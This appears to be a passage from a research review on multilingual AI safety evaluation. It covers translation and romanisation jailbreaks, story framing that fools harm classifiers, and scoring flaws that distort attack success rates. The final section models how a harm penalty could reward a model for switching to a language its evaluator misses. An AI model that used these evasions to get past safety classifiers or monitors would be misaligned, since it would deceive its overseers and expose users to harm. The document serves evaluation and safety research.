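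The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Longer wording and a closing offer of help had little effect, and a made-up source tended to count against an answer. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to mislead. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

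These margins come from comparing answers with each other, so they cannot be read as changes in a harm rate. They are consistent with the joint test by government institutes, in which a judge often accepted harmful answers because they opened with a warning.

The remedy used for script may also help with format. HaloGuard 1.0 used the same layouts and framings, such as code blocks and role-play, for both harmful and harmless training examples, so that no layout or framing predicted the label.

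Attackers can also exploit a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack which generates many candidate answers can accumulate these false positives. Its measured success rate would then rise even if none of the extra "successes" were harmful.

### How the effects compare with a change of language

Changing the style of an answer can mislead evaluators as much as changing its language. Writing answers as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 24 percentage points. HaloGuard 2.0's miss rate was about 18 points higher in Hindi than in English, but only about one point higher in other European languages.

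Romanising Bangla requests raised the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard by 28 and 33 points. On the XSafety benchmark, the older, English-trained NVIDIA guard that Joshi and colleagues tested had a miss rate 56 points higher in Arabic than in English, though part of that gap probably comes from the benchmark. These figures come from different guards and test sets, so they are only roughly comparable.

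The largest gap in the evidence concerns answers in another script. None of these studies gave an evaluator the same harmful answers in native and romanised script, or measured how often models write romanised answers. A change of script may mislead evaluators less in answers than in requests, since the NVIDIA guard's accuracy fell much less on answers than on requests when the language changed.

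## When measured harm falls in another language, is the model safer?

A model whose measured harm falls in another language is often no safer. The model may be refusing more requests or failing at more of them, or the evaluator may be missing more of the harm. Only an increase in refusals makes the model safer in a way that is likely to last. In the most detailed experiment on this question, small models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages because they failed more often, while they refused about as often as in English. Commercial models gave more harmful answers outside English.

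### An experiment with retrieval agents

A retrieval agent is a language model that can fetch web pages before it answers. It can refuse a harmful request either by declining to fetch the page or by fetching it and then declining to help. Nawal and colleagues tested ten such agents on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly assists the harmful task. The languages were English, Chinese, Hindi and four low-resource ones: Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 3 or more counted as harmful.

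The researchers first translated only the request and left the page in English. The table shows what the models did after fetching the page. The four small models are open and have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The commercial models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The shares of refused and failed answers are estimates from an automated audit, and a few borderline answers are left out.

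| Models | Language of the request | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Small | Chinese or Hindi | 58.4% | 26.4% | 14.7% |
| Small | Four low-resource languages | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Commercial | English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Commercial | Chinese or Hindi | 67.2% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Commercial | Four low-resource languages | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

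The small models' harm rate was about 12 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, but only because more of their answers failed. They refused slightly less often in those languages. The commercial models rarely failed in any language, but their refusal rate fell by 16 to 20 points outside English, and they gave harmful answers instead.

To check how well the models understood the requests, the researchers removed the web tool and asked each model to summarise the request in English. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% of those in Igbo and 48.4% of those in Haitian Creole, their best low-resource language. The commercial models identified between 73.5% and 94.7% in the same four languages.

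The fall in harm came mostly from requests that the small models had not understood. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the harm rate on requests they understood was 71.0% in the low-resource languages and 67.9% on the same requests in English. On requests they did not understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages. More than half of those answers were still harmful, probably because the fetched page already contained the harmful material and a model could pass it on without understanding the question.

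These rates also leave out requests that an agent stopped by not fetching the page. On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. The commercial models fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the share rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the increase was not just a greater readiness to use the tool.

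The harm rate among answers can therefore fall while overall harm rises. In Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole, a smaller share of the small models' answers was harmful than in English, but the share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer was 7 to 9 percentage points higher.

### Changing only the language of the answer

Translating a request changes the language the model reads and usually also the language it writes in. To isolate the effect of the answer's language, Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English, translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and told the model to answer either in English or in the language of the page. Translating the page without specifying an answer language had not consistently increased harm.

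The increase in harm mentioned earlier, from 50.3% when English was required to 57.4% when the page's language was required, comes from 1,448 matched cases in which one of the four commercial models fetched the same page under both instructions. Across all answers, the gap was about twice as wide (43.5% versus 57.4%) because the instruction also affected which pages the models fetched.

The researchers checked this increase by rescoring answers back-translated into English, as described earlier, and by having a second judge, GPT-5.5, label all the matched answers.

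| Scoring method | English required | Page's language required | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original answers | 50.3% | 57.4% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, original answers | 48.7% | 54.1% | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o, after back-translation | 50.3% | 56.3% | 6.0 points |

The models did write more harmful answers. Back-translation removed only about one point of the increase, and it should have removed all of it if GPT-4o had just been scoring non-English text more harshly. The increase also appeared with GPT-5.5, which it probably would not have done if the cause were an error peculiar to GPT-4o. The models also refused less often. When they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, the share of refusals fell by 7.8 and 9.9 points, and the harm rate in those two languages rose by 12.3 points.

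Weaker refusal explains only part of this. Among the matched cases, the number of harmful answers rose by 103. Lost refusals accounted for 36 of these, and another 36 came from cases where a model told to answer in English had declined because of a language difficulty, such as the page being in Hindi. The harm rate for English answers was therefore low partly because models sometimes failed to answer.

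The checks have gaps. OpenAI makes both judges and GPT-4.1, which did the back-translation, so all three could share a bias. One native speaker per language checked GPT-4o's scores in English, Chinese and Hindi, and gave exactly the same score for 85%, 81% and 78% of the answers, respectively. No native speaker checked the scores in Igbo or Swahili. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also used as a judge, labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four low-resource languages. It did not score matching English answers, so its labels can't confirm the increase.

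The design also leaves open why the models wrote more harmful answers. The models saw the instruction about language before deciding whether to fetch the page, so the matched cases include only requests for which they fetched it under both instructions. The page was always in the same language as the non-English answer, so a model answering in Hindi could copy from a Hindi page, while a model answering in English had to translate it. Some of the increase may come from easier copying rather than the language itself. Testing an English page with a required Hindi answer would help separate the two effects.

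### What the harmless answers contained

Requiring the small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili instead of English lowered their harm rate on matched cases from 78.6% to 65.4%. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen2.5 3B, which understood 3.7% of Igbo requests and 8.1% of Swahili ones. Requiring answers in Chinese or Hindi made no significant difference.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort the harmless answers by why they were harmless. The "failed" column below combines excuses about language with answers that were generic, confused or garbled. The last column shows answers that GPT-4o had judged harmless but the audit labelled partly or fully harmful, so it is a rough sign of missed harm.

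| Models | Required language | Refused | Failed | Possibly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Chinese | 50.5% | 36.8% | 12.6% |
| Small | Hindi | 30.5% | 64.7% | 4.8% |
| Small | Igbo | 8.9% | 88.9% | 2.2% |
| Small | Swahili | 25.0% | 71.6% | 3.5% |
| Commercial | Chinese | 76.6% | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| Commercial | Hindi | 77.9% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| Commercial | Igbo | 81.3% | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Commercial | Swahili | 90.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

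In Igbo and Swahili together, only 17.9% of the small models' audited answers were refusals, compared with 40.0% in Chinese and Hindi. Failures made up 79.2%, compared with 51.5% in Chinese and Hindi. Even without the generic answers, 62.5% of the Igbo and Swahili answers were failures. Harmless answers from the commercial models were usually refusals.

Missed harm seems to be a minor explanation for most of these models, but not for Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model in the same study. When the researchers audited its answers that had been labeled non-harmful, across all seven languages, they classified 26.3% as possibly harmful and 30.3% as refusals. Nobody checked the audit's labels against human ones, so the broad differences between groups of models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

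### How failed answers come to count as safety

An evaluation that labels answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can count a model's failures as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a report by a volunteer research team, describes a test of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, on harmful requests that mixed English with another language. With only those two labels, the model would score 96% for safety, but it refused only 66% of the requests. About 30% of its answers were "confused", a label that covered incoherent text, answers in the wrong language, and attempts to translate the request instead of answering it.

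The team does not call the confused answers unsafe. They expect these answers to become either refusals or harmful answers as models get better at reading mixed text, but they cannot predict which.

Separate labels can also show a change that doesn't appear in the harm rate at all. The table covers four of the models that Akinode and colleagues tested, giving each English figure followed by the average for African languages.

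| Model | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% → 38.1% | 56.3% → 17.8% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% → 9.0% | 72.1% → 78.7% | 4.8% → 12.3% |

GPT-3.5 had almost the same harm rate in both cases, but its refusals fell by more than two thirds. GPT-5.2 still gave most of its refusals and seldom failed, so its low harm rate in African languages is much better evidence of safety. Grok-4 gave far fewer harmful answers in African languages, and about half of that fall came from an increase in refusals.

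Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show a weakness of the labels. Its answers to 21.9% of the English requests were labelled as failures, although it surely understood those requests. Some of those answers were probably deliberate evasions, so some of the 44.0% labelled as failures in African languages may be too.

A scoring rule can also count failed answers as refusals. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, detects refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", and treats any answer shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal. Under this rule, a confused one-line reply in Yoruba would count as a refusal, while a long, clear refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance. *AfriGuard* (2026), another project on African languages, handles this better by labelling safety and language quality separately. It gives no credit for safety to an answer that is harmless only because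 it is incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language.

The choice of requests also matters. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark to Llama 3.1 8B in English and five other languages. A quarter of them asked for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The copyright requests would have made the model look safer in Yoruba because it was less fluent, so Gaikwad left them out of the results.

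On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 in the other five languages. Gaikwad reads this as a safety gap that English tests miss. But the labels came from a small version of Llama Guard 3, and nobody checked them. If that classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers outside English, the result would look the same even if the model were equally safe in every language.

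Copyright requests also affected the retrieval experiment, where they made up 80 of the 296 requests. When they are included, the small models' harm rate appears to fall from 79.8% in English to 69.4% on the low-resource requests that the models understood. Without them, as reported above, it rises slightly. Any comparison of harm between languages should therefore report copyright requests separately.

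### Does a failed answer mean the model did not understand?

A model can fail to answer a request even when it can work out what the request means. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models refused 93.2% of harmful requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the same requests in romanised Arabic. Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals and made up 64.2% of the answers to romanised requests. Of all 12,000 answers in the study, including those in Hindi and English, only 1.0% contained specific, usable harmful content.

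Bin Safi tested whether the models could read romanised Arabic, since an inability to read it would be the usual explanation. Each test paired a romanised request with four similar requests in Arabic script and measured which one the model judged most likely to match. The models did not have to write an answer, so a refusal could not affect the result. Qwen3 4B picked the right match 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, yet it had refused only 5% of the romanised requests. When the four options were in English, so that it could not rely on matching sounds, it was still right 56.5% of the time.

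Bin Safi then asked five models to rewrite each request in its standard written form and answer their own version. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Gemma 3 4B, they rose from 34% to 86% on romanised Hindi, and the model refused every request written in ordinary Hindi script. Few of the failures turned into harmful answers. These results suggest an answer, at least for these models, to the question that the Cohere Labs team left open. The models mostly refused when they had help with reading.

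A more capable model may behave differently without that help. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, refused 74% of the romanised Arabic requests, far more than most of the others. It also gave specific harmful content in 4.0% of its answers to them, the highest share of any model in that script. Its better reading of romanised Arabic brought back most of the refusals and some of the harmful content. The conversion test used only 50 requests per combination, and Bin Safi did not test any commercial models.

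*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them. In three open models, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply in low-resource languages. But the models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests across 23 languages, though the signal was often weaker. Artificially strengthening that signal restored refusals in many cases. A model that fails or complies in such a language may therefore still have the information it needs to refuse.

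### Why English answers can be more harmful or less

Nawal and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested gave less harmful answers in English than in Chinese or Hindi. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for Punjabi. They wrote harmful requests in persuasive language, translated them into four Indian languages, and tested five open models. For the Punjabi requests about illegal activity, adding an instruction to always answer in English raised the attack success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%, or by about 24 of 180 requests. The lower figure matches the rate they report elsewhere for Gemma 3 4B, so they probably used that model for this test.

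Missed harm in Punjabi is unlikely to explain the drop. On a sample of 100 Punjabi answers, the judge counted 72 as successful attacks and human annotators counted 68, so the judge slightly overstated harm. The added instruction is a bigger concern because Mondal and colleagues compared it with no instruction, and a firm order to respond may itself make a model more compliant. Nawal and colleagues avoided this problem by using two instructions that differed only in the language they named.

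The two results are compatible because a model gives a harmful answer only when it doesn't refuse and is able to write something usable. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests when answering in English and 25% when answering in another language. If it can write a usable answer to 95% of the remaining requests in either language, its harm rate is 57% in English and 71% in the other language. If it can do so for only 60% of the remaining requests in the other language, the harm rate there falls to 45%, below the English rate, even though the model still refuses less often.

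The commercial models could write well in Chinese and Hindi, so their weaker refusals showed up as more harm. A model with 4 billion parameters probably writes much worse in Punjabi, and switching to English lets it give a fuller answer. The small models in the retrieval experiment fit this pattern. Their harm rate was about 13 points higher when they had to answer in English instead of Igbo or Swahili. This increase was similar to the one for Punjabi, though one very weak model accounted for most of the 13 points.

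Lack of ability does not explain every drop in measured harm. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points when it had to answer in Swahili, although it had understood 95.9% of the Swahili requests in the separate test. Refusals across the four commercial models rose by 17.6 points in Swahili, so the drop in GPT-4.1's harm rate probably does reflect more refusals.

Two of the models that Mondal and colleagues tested also had lower attack success rates in Punjabi than in Hindi, but for different reasons:

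| Model | Attack success, Hindi → Punjabi | Refused | Partly complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% → 65.1% | 15.3% → 3.4% | 8.2% → 24.6% |
| Llama 3 Nanda 10B | 68.3% → 23.2% | 15.0% → 55.0% | 9.1% → 6.9% |

Llama 3.1 almost stopped refusing in Punjabi. Its attack success rate still fell, but only because many of its answers were too incomplete to count as successful attacks. Nanda, trained mainly on Hindi and English, refused far more often in Punjabi. Some of those refusals may have been excuses about the language, which the scoring scheme does not separate from refusals because of harm.

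## What do multilingual jailbreak studies show once their scoring is examined?

Multilingual jailbreak studies still show real gaps between languages, but these are smaller and less uniform than the best-known results suggest. Translation alone rarely gets a harmful request past recent commercial models, though it works much more often on some open models. A jailbreak that fails on a commercial model in English can also succeed when translated. Some of the highest published success rates come from counting confused answers as successes, or from giving the attacker several attempts and counting only the best one.

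### The 2023 studies

Two studies from 2023 argued that translation weakens safety training. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with about 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The study's headline rate of 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of these four languages.

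Yong and colleagues translated GPT-4's answers into English, and people then labelled each one as bypassing the safeguards, rejecting the request, or unclear. The "unclear" label kept garbled and off-topic answers from counting as successes. However, an answer could count as a bypass even if it lacked the detail to help anyone.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers translated the models' answers into English, and GPT-4 labelled them safe, unsafe or invalid. On plain requests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When the researchers added a malicious instruction to each request, the average unsafe rate was 80.9% for GPT-3.5 and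 40.7% for GPT-4. Those averages include high-resource languages, so they reflect the effect of the instruction more than the effect of translation.

### How combining languages raises a rate

The four single-language rates for GPT-4 average 35%, less than half of the headline 79%. If attempts in different languages succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

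combined rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

For these four languages the formula gives 84%, close to the 79% that Yong and colleagues observed. The combined rate is the right measure of whether a persistent attacker would succeed. But it exaggerates how much a change of language weakens a model's safety, because the attacker gets four attempts in the low-resource languages and only one in English.

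Extra attempts raise the success rate in English too. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful English requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, their language-model judge counted no successes. When they collected 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) provide a more extreme example in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They turned each of 200 harmful requests into roughly 870 versions across 60 languages by translating it, rephrasing it and changing its details. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the versions, but for 74.5% of the original requests, at least one version got a harmful answer.

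With that many attempts, even a very accurate judge can make enough errors to produce a high combined rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, about 58% of the requests would appear to have succeeded at least once. Neuwinger and colleagues describe their figure as cumulative and distinguish it from the rate per attempt, which is the right one for comparing languages.

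### One attack, three scores

The choice of scorer can reverse the apparent effect of translation. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. One attack translated each request into the same four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues used, translated the answers back into English and kept the best of the four results. The table compares this attack with the original English requests, using rates calculated from the published results for 50 requests and three models.

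| Scorer | Original English requests | Low-resource languages | Rank among the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 12.7% | 96.0% | First |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | First |
| Language-model judge | 8.0% | 2.7% | Last |

Translation broke down the models' safety almost completely according to the first two scorers, but according to the third, the translated requests succeeded less often than the English ones, even though the translated requests had four chances instead of one.

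The judge was Qwen3-30B, which followed the criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to separate useful harmful answers from empty ones. It decides whether an answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published criteria combine these as follows:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, so its ratings for specificity and convincingness must add up to at least 7 out of 10. A confused answer is not a refusal, but it fails because it is neither specific nor convincing.

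The trained classifier learned from pairs of answers in which people preferred one for being helpful or harmless. It does not directly check whether an answer does what the request asked. It counted 40 of the 50 selected Vicuna answers mentioned earlier as successes. Since 31 of those 50 only translated the request back, at least 21 of the successes were only translations.

The classifier counted no successes on an attack that uses fiction, while the judge found a 37.3% success rate. The classifier was not simply more lenient than the judge; it seems to have responded to the style of an answer as well as its content, much like the evaluators that missed harmful answers written as stories.

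The judge's 2.7% is probably closer to the truth for low-resource languages than the other two figures, but nobody labelled the individual answers to confirm it. Machine translation may also have made some harmful answers vaguer, which would lower their scores. The result does not refute the 2023 finding about GPT-4. The three models here are small and probably wrote Zulu or Hmong much worse than GPT-4 did, and Yong and colleagues had people set aside unclear answers.

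### When researchers leave out unusable answers

Researchers who identify unusable answers must still decide how to score them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* appears to keep invalid answers in the total without counting them as unsafe, since its rates on 200 requests are all multiples of half a percentage point. Under this rule, a model that gives more invalid answers will look safer.

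In one of their two tests, Neuwinger and colleagues instead removed empty replies, repeated prompts, endless loops and reasoning that ran out of space before reaching an answer, all before scoring. This prevents failures from counting as safe answers, but the remaining answers are no longer a random sample. Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, got stuck in loops on most Amharic requests, so its 9.0% attack success rate in Amharic covers only the minority of requests that it answered usably.

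The same model also had a rate of 9.0% in Amharic in the other test, but that figure is a share of all the answers the model returned, while the first is a share of only the usable ones. The similarity between the two figures is therefore not a replication.

Suppose a model gives usable answers to a fraction v of the requests, and a fraction a of those answers is harmful. If every answer had been usable, the harm rate could have been as low as v × a, with all the missing answers harmless, or as high as v × a + (1 − v), with all of them harmful. If 30% of answers are usable and 9% of those are harmful, the range is about 3% to 73%.

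The range is much narrower for Apertus 70B across all languages, because about 85% of its answers were usable. Its average rate on translated requests was 14.2%, so the range is roughly 12% to 27%. Even 12% is well above its English rate of 4.3%. The exclusions therefore make the Amharic figure almost meaningless, but they do not explain the model's overall gap between translated and English requests.

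The missing answers probably include more attempts to comply than the remaining ones, because refusals are usually short and a weak model is more likely to fall into a loop in a long answer. If so, leaving out the looping answers makes the model look safer than it would if it wrote better.

### Recent studies of commercial models

More recent tests with human scoring show little effect from translation alone. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 requests from MultiJail to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They labelled every answer by hand as harmful, safe or unrelated. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harm rate above 10% in any language, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu.

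Language clearly affected the mix of the three labels, mainly by changing how many answers were unrelated or nonsensical. When the researchers compared harmful answers with all others, the difference between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). There could still be a small gap. English had the lowest harm rate for every model, and with only 47 requests the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. The researchers also kept only requests that survived machine translation unusually well, so the set may not represent harmful requests in general.

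Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, and conclude that safeguards have improved. The comparison is probably unfair, because the higher figure seems to come from the part of Deng and colleagues' 2023 study that added a malicious instruction, where GPT-3.5 averaged 80.9%. Marx and Dunaiski only translated the requests.

In conversations that spread a harmful goal over several turns, language did affect harm, but English had the highest rate in the automated conversations and came just behind Afrikaans in those led by people:

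| Language | Automated conversations | Conversations led by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The lower success rates in the automated isiZulu and isiXhosa tests came with more unrelated and garbled answers, so they are weak evidence of better safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski blame poor machine translation, because success rose when native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers could adapt to each reply, and they tested only three of the seven models, so better translation may explain only part of the increase.

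*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which can use tools to carry out a task, in English and six other languages. For each of 44 harmful goals, an automated attacker could use up to ten turns and try up to ten plans. The researchers compared languages using hazard ratios. A ratio above 1 means that each new plan was more likely to succeed than in English, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

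GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with the largest effect in Urdu (95% interval 1.18 to 2.08). Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. Some intervals are wide, such as the one for GPT-5.1 in Hindi (0.98 to 1.95), where a fairly large effect cannot be ruled out.

Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain these results. People checked samples in all seven languages and found that both judges had at least 93% recall and at least 98% precision. But Qwen's lower rates in Hindi and Telugu seem to reflect unsuccessful tool use rather than stronger refusals. The conversation records suggest that the agent often called the tools but didn't get a result that served the harmful goal, which counts as a failure under the definition used here.

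### Human raters can also differ between languages

For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), professional translators translated 363 attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish. Each scenario had a text version and a version that included an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

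| Model | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| All four models | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Different people rated the English and Spanish answers, so what looks like a difference between the answers could be a difference between the raters. Ford and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because more lenient Spanish-speaking raters would have lowered the success rates of all four models, and Qwen Omni's rose. This rules out a uniform difference in leniency, but the two groups could still have disagreed about particular kinds of content, which could matter a lot when even a "mildly harmful" answer counts as a success. Having both groups rate the same answers in translation would help show whether they did.

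The cause that Ford and colleagues propose is also doubtful. They suggest that safety training taught the models to recognise persuasive attacks in English but not in Spanish. Such attacks should then have worked better in Spanish, but most worked worse. They may have become less persuasive in translation, but that would not explain why attacks that relied on a harmful image worked better in Spanish.

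The study is still useful evidence against a general rule that models are less safe outside English. It also shows that the safety ranking of models can change with the language. Pixtral Large was the easiest model to attack in English, while Qwen Omni was the easiest in Spanish.

### Which gaps survive careful scoring?

The clearest gaps are in open models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested six models on 200 plain harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled the answers using MultiJail's three labels. The researchers gave it the original answers rather than English translations because their early tests suggested that it labelled the originals more accurately. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in five of the languages.

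| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 15.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

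Judge errors could explain the largest differences only if they were very common. If Llama 3.1 8B's true rate of harmful answers in Bengali were 6%, as in English, GPT-4o would have had to mislabel about half of the harmless answers as harmful to produce the 54% figure. Native speakers labelled 100 answers in each of nine languages as a check, and the agreement scores of 0.70 to 0.86 make so many errors unlikely. The check did not cover Swahili.

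Neuwinger and colleagues also found large gaps in some newer open models, though the direction varied. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests in English and 13.7% on average in translation. For Llama 3.3 70B the rate fell from 8.0% to 5.3%, but that average hides rates well above and well below the English one. The same study measured how often models refused harmless requests with similar wording, which helps to explain the differences:

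| Model and language | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, English | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, Bengali | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |

In these examples, a model that gave more harmful answers in a language also refused fewer harmless requests in that language. This suggests that the language changed how readily the model refused requests in general. A judge that missed refusals in Yoruba could produce a similar pattern, but missed refusals are a much less plausible explanation for the difference between English and Dutch.

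No speakers of these languages checked the labels on the answers, but two other models rescored a sample of answers from two smaller models. The original judge had found more harm in translation in three comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B also found more harm in translation in all three, and Llama Guard 4 did in two. Llama Guard 4 is a weak check here because it is less accurate outside English. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged below 1% both in English and in translation, so open models do not always show a large gap.

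A commercial model that rarely gives unsafe answers to plain requests can still be less safe in some languages than in others. When the ten-language study applied a published jailbreak method optimised for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of unsafe answers was 0% in English, 47.5% in Swahili and 45.0% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15.0% in English to 82.0% in Bengali but fell to 5.0% in Turkish. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of training text cannot be the only reason for these differences. Claude often detected the manipulation attempt in English and may have missed it in other languages. The retrieval experiment by Nawal and colleagues, which used a different kind of task, also found weaker refusals outside English in commercial models.

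The other jailbreak method in the study often worked better in English. With it, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 80.0% of requests in English and 12.0% in Swahili. The researchers suggest that models understand complicated attacks better in high-resource languages. The published rates cannot confirm this because they do not separate refusals from invalid answers.

Two studies support a gap between English and Bengali, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its size. They started from the same 200 requests and tested closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The rates in English were almost the same, at 13.5% and 13.0% respectively, but in Bengali they were 38.0% and 14.0%. The models and judges differed, and Neuwinger and colleagues had altered the requests before translating them, which lowered the rate to 8.0% even in English.

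## Could a penalty for measured harm push a model into a language its evaluator cannot read?

A harm penalty could in principle make a model switch languages, but no published study appears to document this. The closest cases involve other kinds of score. A medical model trained against an English-only fact checker began answering in Chinese, and a translation model trained on a score that did not account for the target language came to write in the wrong language 92% of the time. For a harm penalty to have this effect, the evaluator would have to miss a lot of harm in some language, and the model would have to write in that language at least occasionally during training. The switch would also have to reduce the penalty by more than it lowered the rest of the reward.

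### How the incentive arises

Developers can use a safety classifier or a language-model judge as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. This penalizes the answers that the evaluator flags, which are not always the harmful ones. If the evaluator misses most harm in some language, a harmful answer in that language receives a smaller penalty on average than the same answer in English.

Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 because it does what the user asked, a flag costs 2, and a refusal earns 0. If the evaluator's recall in a language is r, then:

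expected reward for a harmful answer = 1 − 2r

| Answer | Recall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0 |
| Harmful, in English | 0.90 | −0.8 |
| Harmful, in L | 0.40 | +0.2 |
| Harmful, in L, with a wrong-language penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.3 |

If the model can only write in English, refusing earns the most and the harm penalty works as intended. If it can also write in L, a harmful answer in L earns more than a refusal. A wrong-language penalty of 0.5 makes refusing the better option again, but it would be too small if recall in L were 0.20, because the harmful answer would still earn 0.1.

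With these rewards, switching to L increases the model's expected reward whenever recall in L is below 0.5. Measured recall falls on both sides of that threshold, from about 78% for HaloGuard 2.0 on Hindi answers to 37% for Qwen3Guard 8B on implicitly hateful Arabic sentences.

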